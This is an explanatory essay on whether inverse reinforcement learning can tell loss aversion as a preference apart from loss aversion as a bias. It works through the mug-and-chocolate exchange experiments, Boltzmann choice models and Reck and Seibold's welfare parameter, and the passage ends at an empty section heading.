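# Loss Aversion as Reward or as Bias: What Inverse Reinforcement Learning Can and Cannot Identify

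## Exchange experiments and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Loss aversion, which psychologists and economists have studied since the late 1970s, is the tendency to give a loss more weight in choice than a gain of the same size. Both subjects are relevant to exchange experiments, in which people who own a thing often refuse to swap it for something they would have picked about as readily had they owned neither. A program that learns from these refusals could conclude either that giving things up matters to these people in its own right, or that a bias in the way they choose keeps them from getting what they want. Both conclusions can fit the same choices, so which one the program reaches depends heavily on what its designers assumed.

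### The mug and the chocolate bar

Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, ran a simple version of the experiment with three groups of students at the University of Victoria. One class of 76 received coffee mugs and kept them at hand while filling in a short questionnaire. The experimenter then offered to exchange each mug for a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate. Students who wanted to swap held up a coloured paper with the word "trade" on it, and one of four experimenters made the exchange immediately. A second group of 87 followed the same procedure but started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. The 55 students in the third group started with neither good and chose one. The students were familiar with both products, which had similar prices ($4.95 for the mug and about $6 for the chocolate).

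| Starting point | Students | Chose the mug | Chose the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned a mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Owned a chocolate bar | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Owned neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If each student has a fixed ranking of the two goods, regardless of which one they already have, students who prefer the mug will leave with one whatever they started with. Three groups with similar tastes should then end up with similar shares of mugs, near the 56 percent in the free-choice group. Fixed rankings can also be tested without estimating how many students prefer each good. The share of mug owners who trade would be the share of people who prefer chocolate, and the share of chocolate owners who trade would be the share who prefer the mug. Leaving ties aside, those two shares must add up to 100 percent under fixed rankings, but in Knetsch's data they add up to 21 percent.

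The argument depends on the groups having similar tastes to begin with. If the students who received mugs already preferred mugs, that could explain why 89 percent kept them. Random assignment would address this concern because it does not depend on taste. Knetsch calls his groups "comparable" but does not state that he assigned individuals at random, and the mug owners were all in one class. The doubt is fair, although it is hard to believe that tastes in mugs differ by 79 percentage points between groups of students at one university.

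A later experiment deals with this. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes how 77 students at Simon Fraser University were randomly assigned to three roles. Sellers received a mug and stated whether they would give it up at each of a series of prices from $0.25 to $9.25. Buyers, who had no mug, stated whether they would pay each price. Choosers, who also had no mug, decided at each price between receiving the mug and receiving the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same options, since each would end up with either a mug or money. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser switched to the money at $3.12. The median buyer was willing to pay $2.87, close to the choosers' figure, which suggests that people were reluctant mainly to give up the mug and hardly at all to give up cash.

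The same team also let students trade in a market. They first used tokens and told each student the cash value of a token. The number of trades was always within one of the prediction, so the students evidently understood the rules. The team then handed out 22 mugs, one at every other seat. If chance gives half of the mugs to people who like mugs less than their neighbours do, half should change hands, for a total of 11 trades. The students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades over four rounds.

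A fixed ranking could in principle still produce roughly the results in Knetsch's table if about four students in five were indifferent between mug and chocolate, and indifferent people keep what they have. But a small payment should persuade an indifferent person to trade, and owners ask for more than that. In Knetsch's second test, 41 students received chocolate bars and named the least money they would take for them, while 39 others received two dollar bills and named the fewest bars they would take in return. He drew the actual offer at random, so that nobody could gain by misstating a price. On average, students who owned the chocolate valued it at about $1.83, and those who did not valued it at $0.90. Economists still dispute how much of this gap comes from loss aversion rather than other causes, such as the experimental procedure, but a single ranking of goods that ignores who owns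 what does not fit the results.

### The reference point and λ

The best-known explanation is the theory of riskless choice (choice among certain outcomes rather than gambles) that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1991. In this theory, as Kahneman and colleagues summarise it, people judge an option by how it differs from a reference point, which is the holding or expectation against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. If a student already owns a mug, the reference point includes it, so swapping it for a chocolate bar means losing the mug and gaining the bar. For a student who owns neither, both options are gains.

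Loss aversion is the further claim that the loss side weighs more. Write λ (lambda) for the ratio of the two weights. In a simplified version of the theory, let *m* be what the mug is worth to someone as a gain and *c* what the chocolate is worth. Then:

- a student who owns neither takes the mug if *m* > *c*;
- a mug owner trades only if *c* > λ*m*;
- a chocolate owner trades only if *m* > λ*c*.

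With λ = 1, students choose according to the fixed ranking. With λ = 2, a student trades only if the other good is worth more than twice the one in hand, so anyone who values neither good at more than twice the other keeps whichever one the experimenter gave them. Most people probably value mugs and chocolate bars of similar price that closely, which would produce Knetsch's result.

Kahneman and colleagues put λ at about 2 for small or moderate sums of money. A later meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles found a similar mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102, and a lower raw median of 1.69, as summarised in *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) on the blog Healthcare Economist. The prices in the mug and chocolate experiments also differ by a factor of roughly 2 (7.12 to 3.12 and 1.83 to 0.90). One can read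 such a ratio as λ only if people do not treat the money itself as a loss or gain, so the agreement is only suggestive.

An average is also a poor guide to one person's preferences, which are usually what a preference-learning program is meant to learn. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured people's attitudes to gains and losses before running experiments on labour supply and exchange. They found that these attitudes vary substantially and report evidence against the assumption that everybody is loss averse. Their results also fit theories in which the reference point is what a person expected to have, which may differ from what the person holds. Kahneman and colleagues expect loss aversion mainly in owners who acquired a good to use it, and not in shopkeepers selling stock.

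Kahneman and colleagues describe a study by Loewenstein and Kahneman in which half of a class of 63 received pens and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. All the students rated the attractiveness of six possible prizes and then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who owned a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, against 24 percent of the others. Yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did. Kahneman and colleagues take this to mean that ownership adds little to the appeal of a good and mostly adds pain at giving it up. The ratings directly support the claim about appeal, but the claim about pain is an inference, since nobody in the study, as they describe it, rated pain.

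### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning usually trains a program, called the agent, to collect as much reward as it can. The mathematical setting consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and a discount rate makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Knetsch's experiment is a very small example of this setting. Its states are "has a mug", "has chocolate" and "has neither", and an owner's actions are "keep" and "trade".

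Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind an observed policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this resembles revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the practice to long sequences of actions, where an early step may make sense only because of a later one.

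No observer can take the backward step without some assumption about how reward leads to action. The simplest one is that the person acts optimally, always taking an action with the highest value. Here "value" means the total discounted reward that the person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, written *Q\**(*s*, *a*). Because people make mistakes, many algorithms assume Boltzmann choice instead, under which better actions are merely more likely:

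$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

β measures how consistently a person chooses the option with the higher value. Skalse and Abate call it a temperature, though a higher β means less noise. In a single choice with nothing after it, the value of each option is just its reward. If the mug is worth 2 and the chocolate 1, a person with β close to 0 picks the mug about half the time. The share rises to 73 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3. As β grows without limit, Boltzmann choice approaches optimal choice.

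An observer can also use the formula to infer rewards from choices, since β times the difference in reward between two options equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If we set β = 1 and treat each of Knetsch's groups as one noisy chooser, the choices of students who owned neither good imply that the mug is worth 0.24 more than the chocolate. The mug owners' choices imply 2.09 more, and the chocolate owners' 2.20 less. Treating a group as one chooser is a fiction, because a split vote may equally come from consistent people with different tastes. No single pair of rewards for "mug" and "chocolate" yields all three numbers. About 47 percent of the owners ended up with a mug, so an algorithm that fitted a single pair to the two groups of owners alone would infer that people hardly care which good they get and choose almost at random, even though about nine in ten owners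 kept what they had.

Either the reward or the assumption about choice has to change. The planner is the map *p* from a reward function *R* to behaviour, and it contains all of a person's rationality and bias. If π is the observed policy, any pair of planner and reward function that satisfies *p*(*R*) = π is a decomposition of the behaviour. Optimal choice is one planner, and Boltzmann choice with a given β is another. Skalse and Abate call the planner that an algorithm assumes a "behavioural model", and they acknowledge that the standard ones are too simple for human beings. They write that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

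### Reward or planner

Loss aversion can go into either *R* or *p*. We can split the worth of an outcome into intrinsic utility, its value apart from any comparison, and a gain-loss term, which depends on how the outcome differs from the reference point. The reward reading counts the gain-loss term as part of *R*. The formalism allows this because what a person owns is part of the state, so a reward function can penalize giving up a mug. On this reading, the student who keeps the mug is getting what she wants. The bias reading leaves only intrinsic utility in *R* and moves the gain-loss term into *p*, so the same student may be passing up a good that would make her better off. The question is which reading is right, and whether any data could show it.

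Economists tend to describe loss aversion as a preference, while computer scientists tend to describe it as a feature of behaviour. O'Donoghue and Sprenger's (2018) survey of the economics, *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, takes "gain-loss utility" as its main subject. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) name prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory from which loss aversion comes, as something that a more realistic behavioural model might incorporate. These conventions don't show whether loss aversion is a reward or a bias, and for some purposes the choice matters little. Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a program meant only to imitate someone can use a reward function that misstates the person's intentions, as long as it helps the imitation.

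If a program acting on a person's behalf treats her loss aversion as part of her reward when it is a bias, the program will turn down swaps that would have left her better off. If it treats the aversion as a bias when she does mind losing things, it will trade away her possessions for small improvements and impose a loss on her each time.

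## Two models that predict the same choices

Economists who evaluate policies have the same difficulty as the designers of such a program. If a reform makes people give something up, the economists need to know whether to count people's reluctance as a harm. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent the two possible answers with a number that is either 0 or 1. They had taxes and pensions in mind, but the notation also applies to choices about mugs.

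### The parameter π

In their model, a person spends an income *z* on an amount *x* of some good, at price *p*, and on an amount *y* of everything else. Her reference point for the good is *r*. Of all the combinations she can afford, she chooses the one with the highest value of

$$U(x, y, r) = u(x) + y + v(x, r)$$

Reck and Seibold call *U* "decision utility" because it generates her behaviour. The part *u*(*x*) + *y* is intrinsic utility, and *v*(*x*, *r*) is the gain-loss term. They assume fairly little about *v* except that it is zero when she ends up at her reference point and, around that point, steeper for losses than for gains. In the simplest version, she suffers a fixed penalty for each unit she falls short of *r* and gets no bonus for exceeding it.

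A separate formula gives her welfare, meaning how well off she actually is:

$$U^*(x, y) = u(x) + y + \pi\, v(x, r), \qquad \pi \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting π = 1 gives the reward reading. The gain-loss term counts in full, so *U*\* equals *U* and her choices reveal what is good for her. In the bias reading, π = 0 and her welfare is intrinsic utility alone. *U*\* then describes the choices she ought to make, and her actual choices can differ from those. Reck and Seibold interpret intrinsic utility as a guide to what she would choose in a setting without gain-loss payoffs, and they acknowledge that we may never observe her in such a setting.

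The person maximises *U*, and π does not appear in *U*, so the model predicts the same choices for π = 1 as for π = 0 at any prices, incomes and reference points. More data of this kind can sharpen the estimates of *u* and *v*, but an observer who starts out thinking the two readings equally likely should still think so however many choices they see.

The one exception is an observer who already believes that extreme loss aversion is more likely to be a bias than mild loss aversion is. Learning that someone's loss aversion is extreme would move her towards π = 0. But she would learn from the choices only how strong the loss aversion is, and the rest of the inference would come from her prior belief. The problem also extends beyond loss aversion, since a general impossibility theorem covers planners and reward functions of every kind.

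Reck and Seibold call the value of π a "normative judgment" that whoever evaluates the policy has to make. They work out the consequences of each value, and for some policies they reach the same conclusion under both values about whether people gain.

### The mug example in numbers

O'Donoghue and Sprenger write a model of this kind for exchange experiments. It draws on *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2002), which combines gain-loss utility with the ordinary "consumption utility" of economics. In O'Donoghue and Sprenger's version, a gain or loss is a difference in intrinsic utility, and the same weights apply to every good. Gains have weight η (eta), which measures how much gain-loss utility matters relative to intrinsic utility, and losses have weight ηλ.

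Suppose the mug and the chocolate bar each have intrinsic utility 1, gains have weight 1, and losses have weight 2. A mug owner who keeps the mug gets its intrinsic utility and has no gain or loss, so keeping scores 1. If she trades, she gets the chocolate's intrinsic utility of 1, plus 1 for gaining the chocolate, minus 2 for losing the mug, so trading scores 0. Keeping and trading have the same scores for a chocolate owner.

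If owners always took the option with the higher score, nobody would trade. Boltzmann choice allows for some inconsistency, and with β = 2.2 it gives

$$P(\text{trade}) = \frac{e^{2.2 \times 0}}{e^{2.2 \times 0} + e^{2.2 \times 1}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9.03} \approx 0.10$$

So about 10 percent of each group trades, roughly as in Knetsch's experiment. For students who own neither good, both options are gains that score 2 each, so half should choose the mug, which is also close to what he found.

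The match for the owners is not evidence for the model, because 2.2 is simply the logarithm of nine-to-one odds. Other numbers would fit equally well. If we double both gain-loss weights and halve β, keeping still scores 1, trading now scores −1, and 10 percent still trade.

Now we can move the gain-loss term from the reward to the planner. On the reward reading, the reward function gives a mug owner 1 for keeping and 0 for trading, and the planner is ordinary Boltzmann choice. On the bias reading, the reward function gives her 1 either way, since she ends up with a good worth 1 in both cases. The planner first adds the gain-loss term to the reward and only then applies the Boltzmann formula:

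$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,[R(s,a) + v(s,a)]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,[R(s,a') + v(s,a')]\big)}$$

| For an owner of either good | Reward reading (π = 1) | Bias reading (π = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for trading | 0 | 1 |
| Planner adds to keeping | 0 | 0 |
| Planner adds to trading | 0 | −1 |
| Total for keeping | 1 | 1 |
| Total for trading | 0 | 0 |
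| Share who trade | 10% | 10% |

The Boltzmann formula uses only the totals, which are the same in both models. The totals also match for students who own neither good, because each option has either a reward of 2 or a reward of 1 plus 1 added by the planner. This holds for any numbers, because we can move any gain-loss term from the reward to the planner without changing the total.

A planner has to turn every possible reward function into behaviour, including ones nobody has observed. The second planner can do this, so it does more than reproduce this one table. Given any two values for the mug and the chocolate, and who owns what, it computes the gain and the loss, weights them 1 and 2, and adds them. It describes a chooser as completely as plain Boltzmann choice does.

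The two readings have different implications for the student's interests, and the difference is easier to see when the goods are unequal. Suppose the chocolate has intrinsic utility 1.4 and the mug still has 1. For a mug owner, keeping scores 1 and trading scores 1.4 + 1.4 − 2 = 0.8. Both readings predict that about 39 percent of mug owners will trade. On the reward reading, those who trade end up 0.2 worse off than if they had kept the mug. On the bias reading, they end up 0.4 better off, and the majority who keep their mugs are making a mistake.

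Both readings give keeping the mug a value of 1. Reck and Seibold point out that the gain-loss term is zero when someone stays at the reference point, so decision utility and welfare are equal there for either value of π. The readings differ only in how good it would be to trade, and most owners never trade.

The example also shows that λ has a slightly different meaning once intrinsic utility is a separate term. Without noise, an owner with these weights trades when the other good is worth more than 1.5 times her own, although losses have twice the weight of gains. For each unit of a good's value, giving it up lowers her utility by 3 (1 in intrinsic utility and 2 from the loss), and acquiring it raises her utility by 2 (1 in intrinsic utility and 1 from the gain). The general ratio is (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). A program that took the observed ratio to be λ would underestimate λ.

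### Leaving ownership out of the state

Both versions of the example record what each student owned at the start. A designer might reasonably prefer a simpler model, with one reward for ending up with a mug and one for ending up with chocolate. With an ordinary Boltzmann planner and equal numbers of mug owners and chocolate owners, this model gives the two goods equal rewards. It therefore predicts that half of each group will trade, but only a tenth do. The rewards would also be nearly equal for Knetsch's owners.

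*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general result about cases like this, which involve "hidden context", meaning anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the program's data. When there is hidden context, standard preference learning, which fits Boltzmann choice to comparisons between pairs of options, ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. In the mug example, mug owners prefer the mug with probability 0.9 and chocolate owners prefer it with probability 0.1, so the mug and the chocolate both average 0.5.

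That average depends on the share of students who received mugs. If four-fifths had received them, 74 percent would have ended up with one. A program using β = 2.2 would then estimate that the mug is worth 0.48 more than the chocolate, although every student in the example values the two equally. It would be treating an effect of how the experimenter handed out the goods as a preference.

No one would notice the error if the data contained only final holdings. Valuing the two goods equally would fit that data perfectly, since the program would predict that half of the students leave with a mug, and half of them do. Data on who started with which good would make the misfit obvious, but, as with Knetsch's data, no single pair of values for the goods would fix it. As long as the reward covers only final holdings, the designer can correct the predictions only by changing the planner.

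The designer would then arrive at the bias reading without any evidence for it over the reward reading. On the reward reading, a student dislikes giving up a mug, but a reward function that covers only final holdings cannot represent giving it up. The designer excluded this reading before any data arrived, by choosing what the reward could depend on. The bias reading needs the ownership record too, because the planner uses it to compute the gain-loss term. If the designer leaves ownership out of the model altogether, neither reading is available and the program is left with a tie.

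The inferred rewards also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the program assigns rewards to "keep" and "trade" without knowing what anyone owns. A reward of 1 for keeping and 0 for trading fits both groups of owners exactly, because "keep" already refers to whatever each student owns. If the designer describes the same choices as "take the mug" and "take the chocolate", the best fit is again a tie. The same students would appear to dislike trading under the first description and to have hardly any preference under the second.

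A designer can just as easily make the opposite choice. If the reward may depend on ownership and the planner must be ordinary Boltzmann choice, only the reward can account for the asymmetry. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) is an example of how loosely people treat this decision. Its title refers to biases, but the paper implements loss aversion through "loss-averse rewards", which amplify the penalty for a negative outcome. It argues that the best policy under these rewards may differ from the best one under the unbiased rewards.

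An even chance of winning 3 or losing 2 is worth 0.5 on average, which beats a certain 0.2. If losses count double, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the certain 0.2 is better. An agent that then takes the 0.2 is acting optimally for its own reward function. It is biased only relative to the reward function its designers regard as correct. This does no harm in simulating how investors behave, but an observer could not infer from the agent's trades which reward function its designers regard as correct.

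### The causal question and the normative question

The causal question of what produces the asymmetry in people's choices is separate from the normative question of whether that cause counts as part of what they want or as a bias. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) make a similar distinction for the study of decisions in general, between a normative analysis of rationality and a descriptive analysis of people's beliefs and preferences as they are. In slides presenting their work, Reck and Seibold (2025) separate the two problems for reference dependence. They call the many competing formulas for the gain-loss term "positive ambiguity" (economists use "positive" to mean descriptive) and the uncertainty over π "normative ambiguity".

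Data can help answer the causal question. A reference-dependent model's predictions depend on where the reference point is, which the theory leaves unspecified, and on how people weigh gains and losses. Experiments can test assumptions about both. For instance, O'Donoghue and Sprenger show that if the same weights apply to every good, the ratio of the seller's price to the chooser's should equal the ratio of the chooser's price to the buyer's. The first ratio reflects loss aversion for mugs and the second reflects loss aversion for money.

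The median prices in the Simon Fraser experiment give a first ratio of about 2.3 and a second of about 1.1, which are far from equal. With η = 1, they correspond to a λ of about 3.6 for mugs and 1.2 for money. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that early experiments typically found the same pattern, and that researchers took it as evidence of much stronger loss aversion for goods than for money. So these prices are evidence against one specific formula for *v*, and the evidence is equally strong whether π is 1 or 0.

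Another kind of evidence comes from measuring loss aversion in one task and using it to predict behaviour in another. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe an experiment in which Fehr and Goette randomly varied the wages of bicycle messengers. Messengers on higher wages worked more shifts but earned less per shift. One would expect this if each messenger had a target for the day's earnings and treated anything below it as a loss, because a higher wage gets him to the target sooner, after which he has less incentive to continue. Fehr and Goette also measured some messengers' loss aversion separately, and these measurements predicted the fall in earnings per shift.

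This is better evidence for a gain-loss term than the exchange shares, since a fitted β could not have produced the prediction. It still doesn't show whether the messengers who went home early were serving their own interests. A messenger may be happier stopping once he meets his target, or he may be giving up money on the days when it is easiest to earn.

Choices that seem loss-averse can come from an agent with no gain-loss term at all. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies a risk-neutral agent that plans optimally over many steps in an environment where some states are catastrophic. Near those states, the agent plays safe even when a risky option is better on average, because a loss there could end its chance of any later reward. To an observer who considers one choice at a time, this looks like loss aversion. The apparent λ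 is highest near the boundary of the region where the agent plays safe, and it levels off at a constant further away.

Observing this agent and one with a fixed λ at different distances from catastrophe could in principle distinguish them. If the caution came from this kind of planning, the normative question would be mostly settled, because the agent would be pursuing an ordinary reward and doing it well. But swapping a mug for a chocolate bar carries no risk of ruin, so this account is much more plausible for large gambles than for the exchange experiments. The normative question remains when the evidence supports a gain-loss term.

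### What the survey leaves unresolved

O'Donoghue and Sprenger mostly avoid the normative question. They use "preferences" for models that predict what people do, not what people would like to do. So economists who call loss aversion a preference are not necessarily endorsing the reward reading. O'Donoghue and Sprenger end their survey with several unresolved questions, starting with welfare. Perhaps the most important, in their view, is whether gain-loss utility should have normative weight, or, in Reck and Seibold's notation, what π is.

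They say it seems natural to count the gain-loss term if it represents real feelings of pleasure and pain. But they also say that fairly innocuous changes in experimental procedure seem to make people reclassify gains as losses, which casts doubt on whether the term should count.

An example from Kahneman and Tversky, which O'Donoghue and Sprenger discuss earlier in the survey, shows how small the change can be. One group of people receives 1,000, then chooses between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. Most take the 500. Another group receives 2,000, then chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Most gamble. Yet both groups face the same choice between a total of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people ignore the initial sum and consider only the gains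 and losses that follow.

It seems hard to claim that these people want different things depending on whether the experimenter mentions 1,000 or 2,000 first, which is a good but not conclusive reason to be wary of the reward reading. The example shows that wording can move the reference point, but a loss from the new point may hurt just as much. Someone who has just heard that she has 2,000 may really mind losing half of it. Whether a program should respect a feeling that depends on wording is a normative question, and more experiments of the same type would not answer it.

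Reck and Seibold wrote in 2023 that researchers widely recognise the problem but have not resolved it. They take the same approach in the published version (2026), where the effects that matter for welfare still depend on whether reference dependence reflects a bias.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger also raise the possibility that people forecast their own feelings badly, which doesn't fit neatly into either reading. Someone who adapts quickly to a change in what she owns but doesn't anticipate this will act as if her gain-loss utility were larger than it is. In the mug example, suppose giving up a mug really hurts by 1.5 but owners choose as if it hurt by 2. Trading is then worth 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 to them, halfway between the 0 of the reward reading and the 1 of the bias reading. Part of the gain-loss term would belong in the reward and the rest in the planner, as if π were one half, which Reck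 and Seibold do not allow. The share of owners who trade would still be 10 percent.

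## Other reasons people keep what they hold

The mug example assumed that a gain-loss term keeps owners from trading. This assumption, unlike the value of π, can be tested by experiment, because rival explanations predict different behaviour when the experimenter changes the stakes, the procedure or what people expect to happen. Owners may be reluctant to take an active step. They may infer something from being handed a mug, or they may be unsure which good they would enjoy more and stay with the one they have. If loss aversion is the cause, people may measure the loss against what they expected to have, which is not always what they own.

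A program that picks the wrong explanation can fit every choice it has seen and still go wrong on the next one.

### A fixed reluctance to act

Suppose an owner has no gain-loss term, but trading lowers her score by 1 whatever the goods are, perhaps because of inertia or the effort of making the exchange. If the mug and the chocolate are each worth 1, keeping scores 1 and trading scores 1 − 1 = 0. Loss aversion gave the same scores, so with β = 2.2 about 10 percent trade under either explanation. Students who own neither good have to pick one anyway, so neither choice is penalized and they split evenly under either explanation too.

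Now double both intrinsic utilities and leave everything else alone. With loss aversion, keeping scores 2. Trading scores 2 for the new good, plus 2 for gaining it, minus 4 for losing the old one, which comes to 0. With the fixed cost, keeping scores 2 and trading scores 2 − 1 = 1. The predicted shares of owners who trade are

$$\text{loss aversion: } \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.2 \times 2}} \approx 0.012 \qquad\qquad \text{fixed cost: } \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.2 \times 1}} \approx 0.10$$

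In a group of 87 owners, that is a difference between about one trade and about nine.

One problem for the test is that doubling the quantity may not double the utility, since a second mug is usually worth less than the first. The experimenter would do better to use more valuable goods and measure their value with people who own neither good. Exact doubling isn't necessary, though, because loss aversion still predicts that fewer than 4 percent of people will trade if utilities rise by only half.

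A change in β would be a more serious problem. If the noise in people's choices grew in proportion to the stakes, doubling the stakes would halve β to 1.1, and loss aversion would then predict 10 percent and the fixed cost 25 percent. A result of 10 percent would support the fixed cost if β had stayed constant, but loss aversion if β had halved. Researchers could check which had happened by asking people who own neither good to choose between two goods of unequal value. Doubling both values should increase the share who pick the better good if β is constant, and leave that share unchanged if β halves.

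λ has to stay constant as well. With equally valuable goods and η = 1, keeping beats trading by (λ − 1) times the value of one good. If λ fell from 2 to 1.5 when the value doubled, the difference would still be 1, and loss aversion would predict 10 percent just as the fixed cost does.

*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) explores a λ of this kind. It presents a theory, without new data, of the gap between the least people will accept for a good and the most they will pay for it. A buyer gains the good and loses money, while a seller loses the good and gains money. If people value both in proportion to the amount, someone with λ = 2 sells a good worth $1 for $2 and buys it for $0.50. For a good worth $2, the prices are $4 and $1, so the gap doubles. A constant λ therefore does not predict that the gap closes as transactions get larger. Charles-Cadogan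 proposes that λ moves towards 1 as transactions become larger or more familiar.

If λ shrank as the stakes grew, the doubling test would be weaker, but Charles-Cadogan's paper gives little reason to expect this. Its axioms make λ rise with the size of the gain and fall with the size of the loss, and doubling the goods doubles both. In one of its examples, λ depends only on the ratio between them, so doubling would not change it. To show the gap closing, the paper uses a formula in which λ falls from 1.05 for one unit to 1.00002 for a hundred, but the formula is an illustration, and Charles-Cadogan did not fit it to data.

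Two experiments described earlier allow a crude comparison across stakes. Sellers of mugs at Simon Fraser asked for $4.25 more than buyers would pay, and Knetsch's owners of chocolate valued it at $0.93 more than students who held money did. A fixed cost of trading should produce similar gaps in dollars, but the gap for mugs is more than four times the gap for chocolate. The ratios are much closer, at about 2.5 for the mugs and 2.0 for the chocolate, as expected if reluctance to trade grew with the value of the good. This evidence favours loss aversion over a fixed cost, but only weakly, because the people and procedures differed.

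The Simon Fraser design also makes inertia unlikely to be the main cause. Sellers had to answer at every price, so keeping the mug took about as much effort as giving it up. People who were generally reluctant to trade should also have held on to their tokens, but students in the market experiments traded tokens about as often as predicted.

### What being handed a mug suggests

An owner who was given a mug by the experimenter may also infer that the mug is the better product, or that it is a present and handing it back would be rude. Knetsch's students had to hold up a card to trade but could keep what they had by doing nothing, which could easily have suggested that keeping was normal.

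Inferences about quality would have to be large to produce Knetsch's result. In the mug example, a mug owner with no gain-loss term would have to believe the mug is worth 2 when people who own neither good think it is worth 1, and chocolate owners would have to make the same upward revision for chocolate. Knetsch's students knew both products, so they had little to learn about quality from being given one. In the study of pens and chocolate bars that Kahneman and colleagues describe, owners did not rate pens as more attractive than other students did. Neither fact is evidence against the possibility that students kept their gifts out of politeness, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to.

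A better test changes the procedure so that only loss aversion still predicts few trades. The experimenter could toss a coin in front of each student to decide who gets what, collect decisions in private, and have everyone fill in the same form whether they keep or trade. Students who trade would still lose a good they own. If about half of them now trade, the old procedure caused the asymmetry. Economists have run exchange experiments on this principle, and some have found that the asymmetry disappears.

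Defenders of loss aversion can reply that a student who has just watched a coin flip determine whether she gets a mug or a chocolate bar may not yet think of the mug as hers. Her reference point would then exclude the mug, and she would have nothing to lose by trading it. O'Donoghue and Sprenger's remark that innocuous changes in procedure seem to make people reclassify gains as losses fits this reply. The reply may be right, but if theorists can move the reference point after each result, they can explain any share of trades between 10 and 50 percent. It is therefore persuasive only if there is evidence, other than the trades, of where the reference point was.

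If politeness to an experimenter produces most of the asymmetry, the choices Knetsch's students made are weak evidence of whether people mind losing their own belongings. A program that applied λ = 2 from such data to someone's household goods would then replace them far too rarely.

### Unsure tastes and unfamiliar trades

Someone who doesn't know how much she would enjoy a good has a reason to be cautious about trading it. Charles-Cadogan cites "Cautious Utility" (Cerreia-Vioglio et al., 2024) as an account in which caution about uncertain trade-offs explains the gap between selling and buying prices without loss aversion.

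Suppose a student follows a simple rule in that spirit. She thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her, and she gives up what she has only if the change is an improvement at every value in that range. As a buyer she pays at most $3, because at any higher price she might be overpaying. As a seller she asks for at least $7, because any lower price might be less than the mug is worth to her. As a chooser, who will get either a mug or money, she can count on only $3 of value from the mug, so she takes the money once it exceeds $3.

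The numbers $3 and $7 are chosen to fit the Simon Fraser prices, but the rule implies that choosers and buyers name the same price whatever the range is, as they nearly did there. Loss aversion can match those prices only if λ is much higher for mugs than for money. Caution directly explains why mugs and money differ, since everyone knows what a dollar is worth.

Doubling the stakes would not separate caution from loss aversion. If a student's uncertainty about a good is proportional to its value, doubling the value doubles the worst case, and the predicted share of trades falls to about 1 percent under both explanations. Letting people get to know the goods should separate the two explanations. A student who has drunk from the mug for a week and eaten some of the chocolate should have a narrower range of values in mind. Her selling and buying prices should then move closer together if the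 cause is caution, but stay apart if it is loss aversion.

People may also be uncertain about the trade itself. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish "choice uncertainty" from "trade uncertainty" and point out that either could produce an exchange asymmetry. Choice uncertainty is doubt about how much one will enjoy a good. Trade uncertainty is unfamiliarity with the risks and costs of exchanging goods, such as the risk of being offered a bad deal. Practice at swapping unrelated goods should reduce trade uncertainty without changing people's doubts about how much they would enjoy a mug or chocolate.

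In 2003, the economist John List published a finding that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market showed no exchange asymmetry, which suggested that people need a lot of market experience to overcome it. Engelmann and Hollard wanted to understand this finding, and laboratory results like theirs suggest that people may need less experience.

Dealers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to experience. Perhaps people who hate giving things up don't become dealers. An experimenter can control for this selection by inducing some people to enter a market and comparing them with people who were not induced. Field evidence of this kind shows that those who entered became more willing to trade. So experience itself seems to have an effect, although selection may still account for part of the difference between dealers and everyone else.

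It is much less clear why experience has this effect. Practice could reduce trade uncertainty, teach people what they like, or lower λ. It could also leave λ unchanged and shift the reference point, because someone who trades every week may think of her goods as stock to resell, and Kahneman and colleagues did not expect loss aversion for such goods. The absence of an asymmetry among dealers is therefore weak evidence against loss aversion in people who plan to drink from their mugs.

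### Selling prices and gambles

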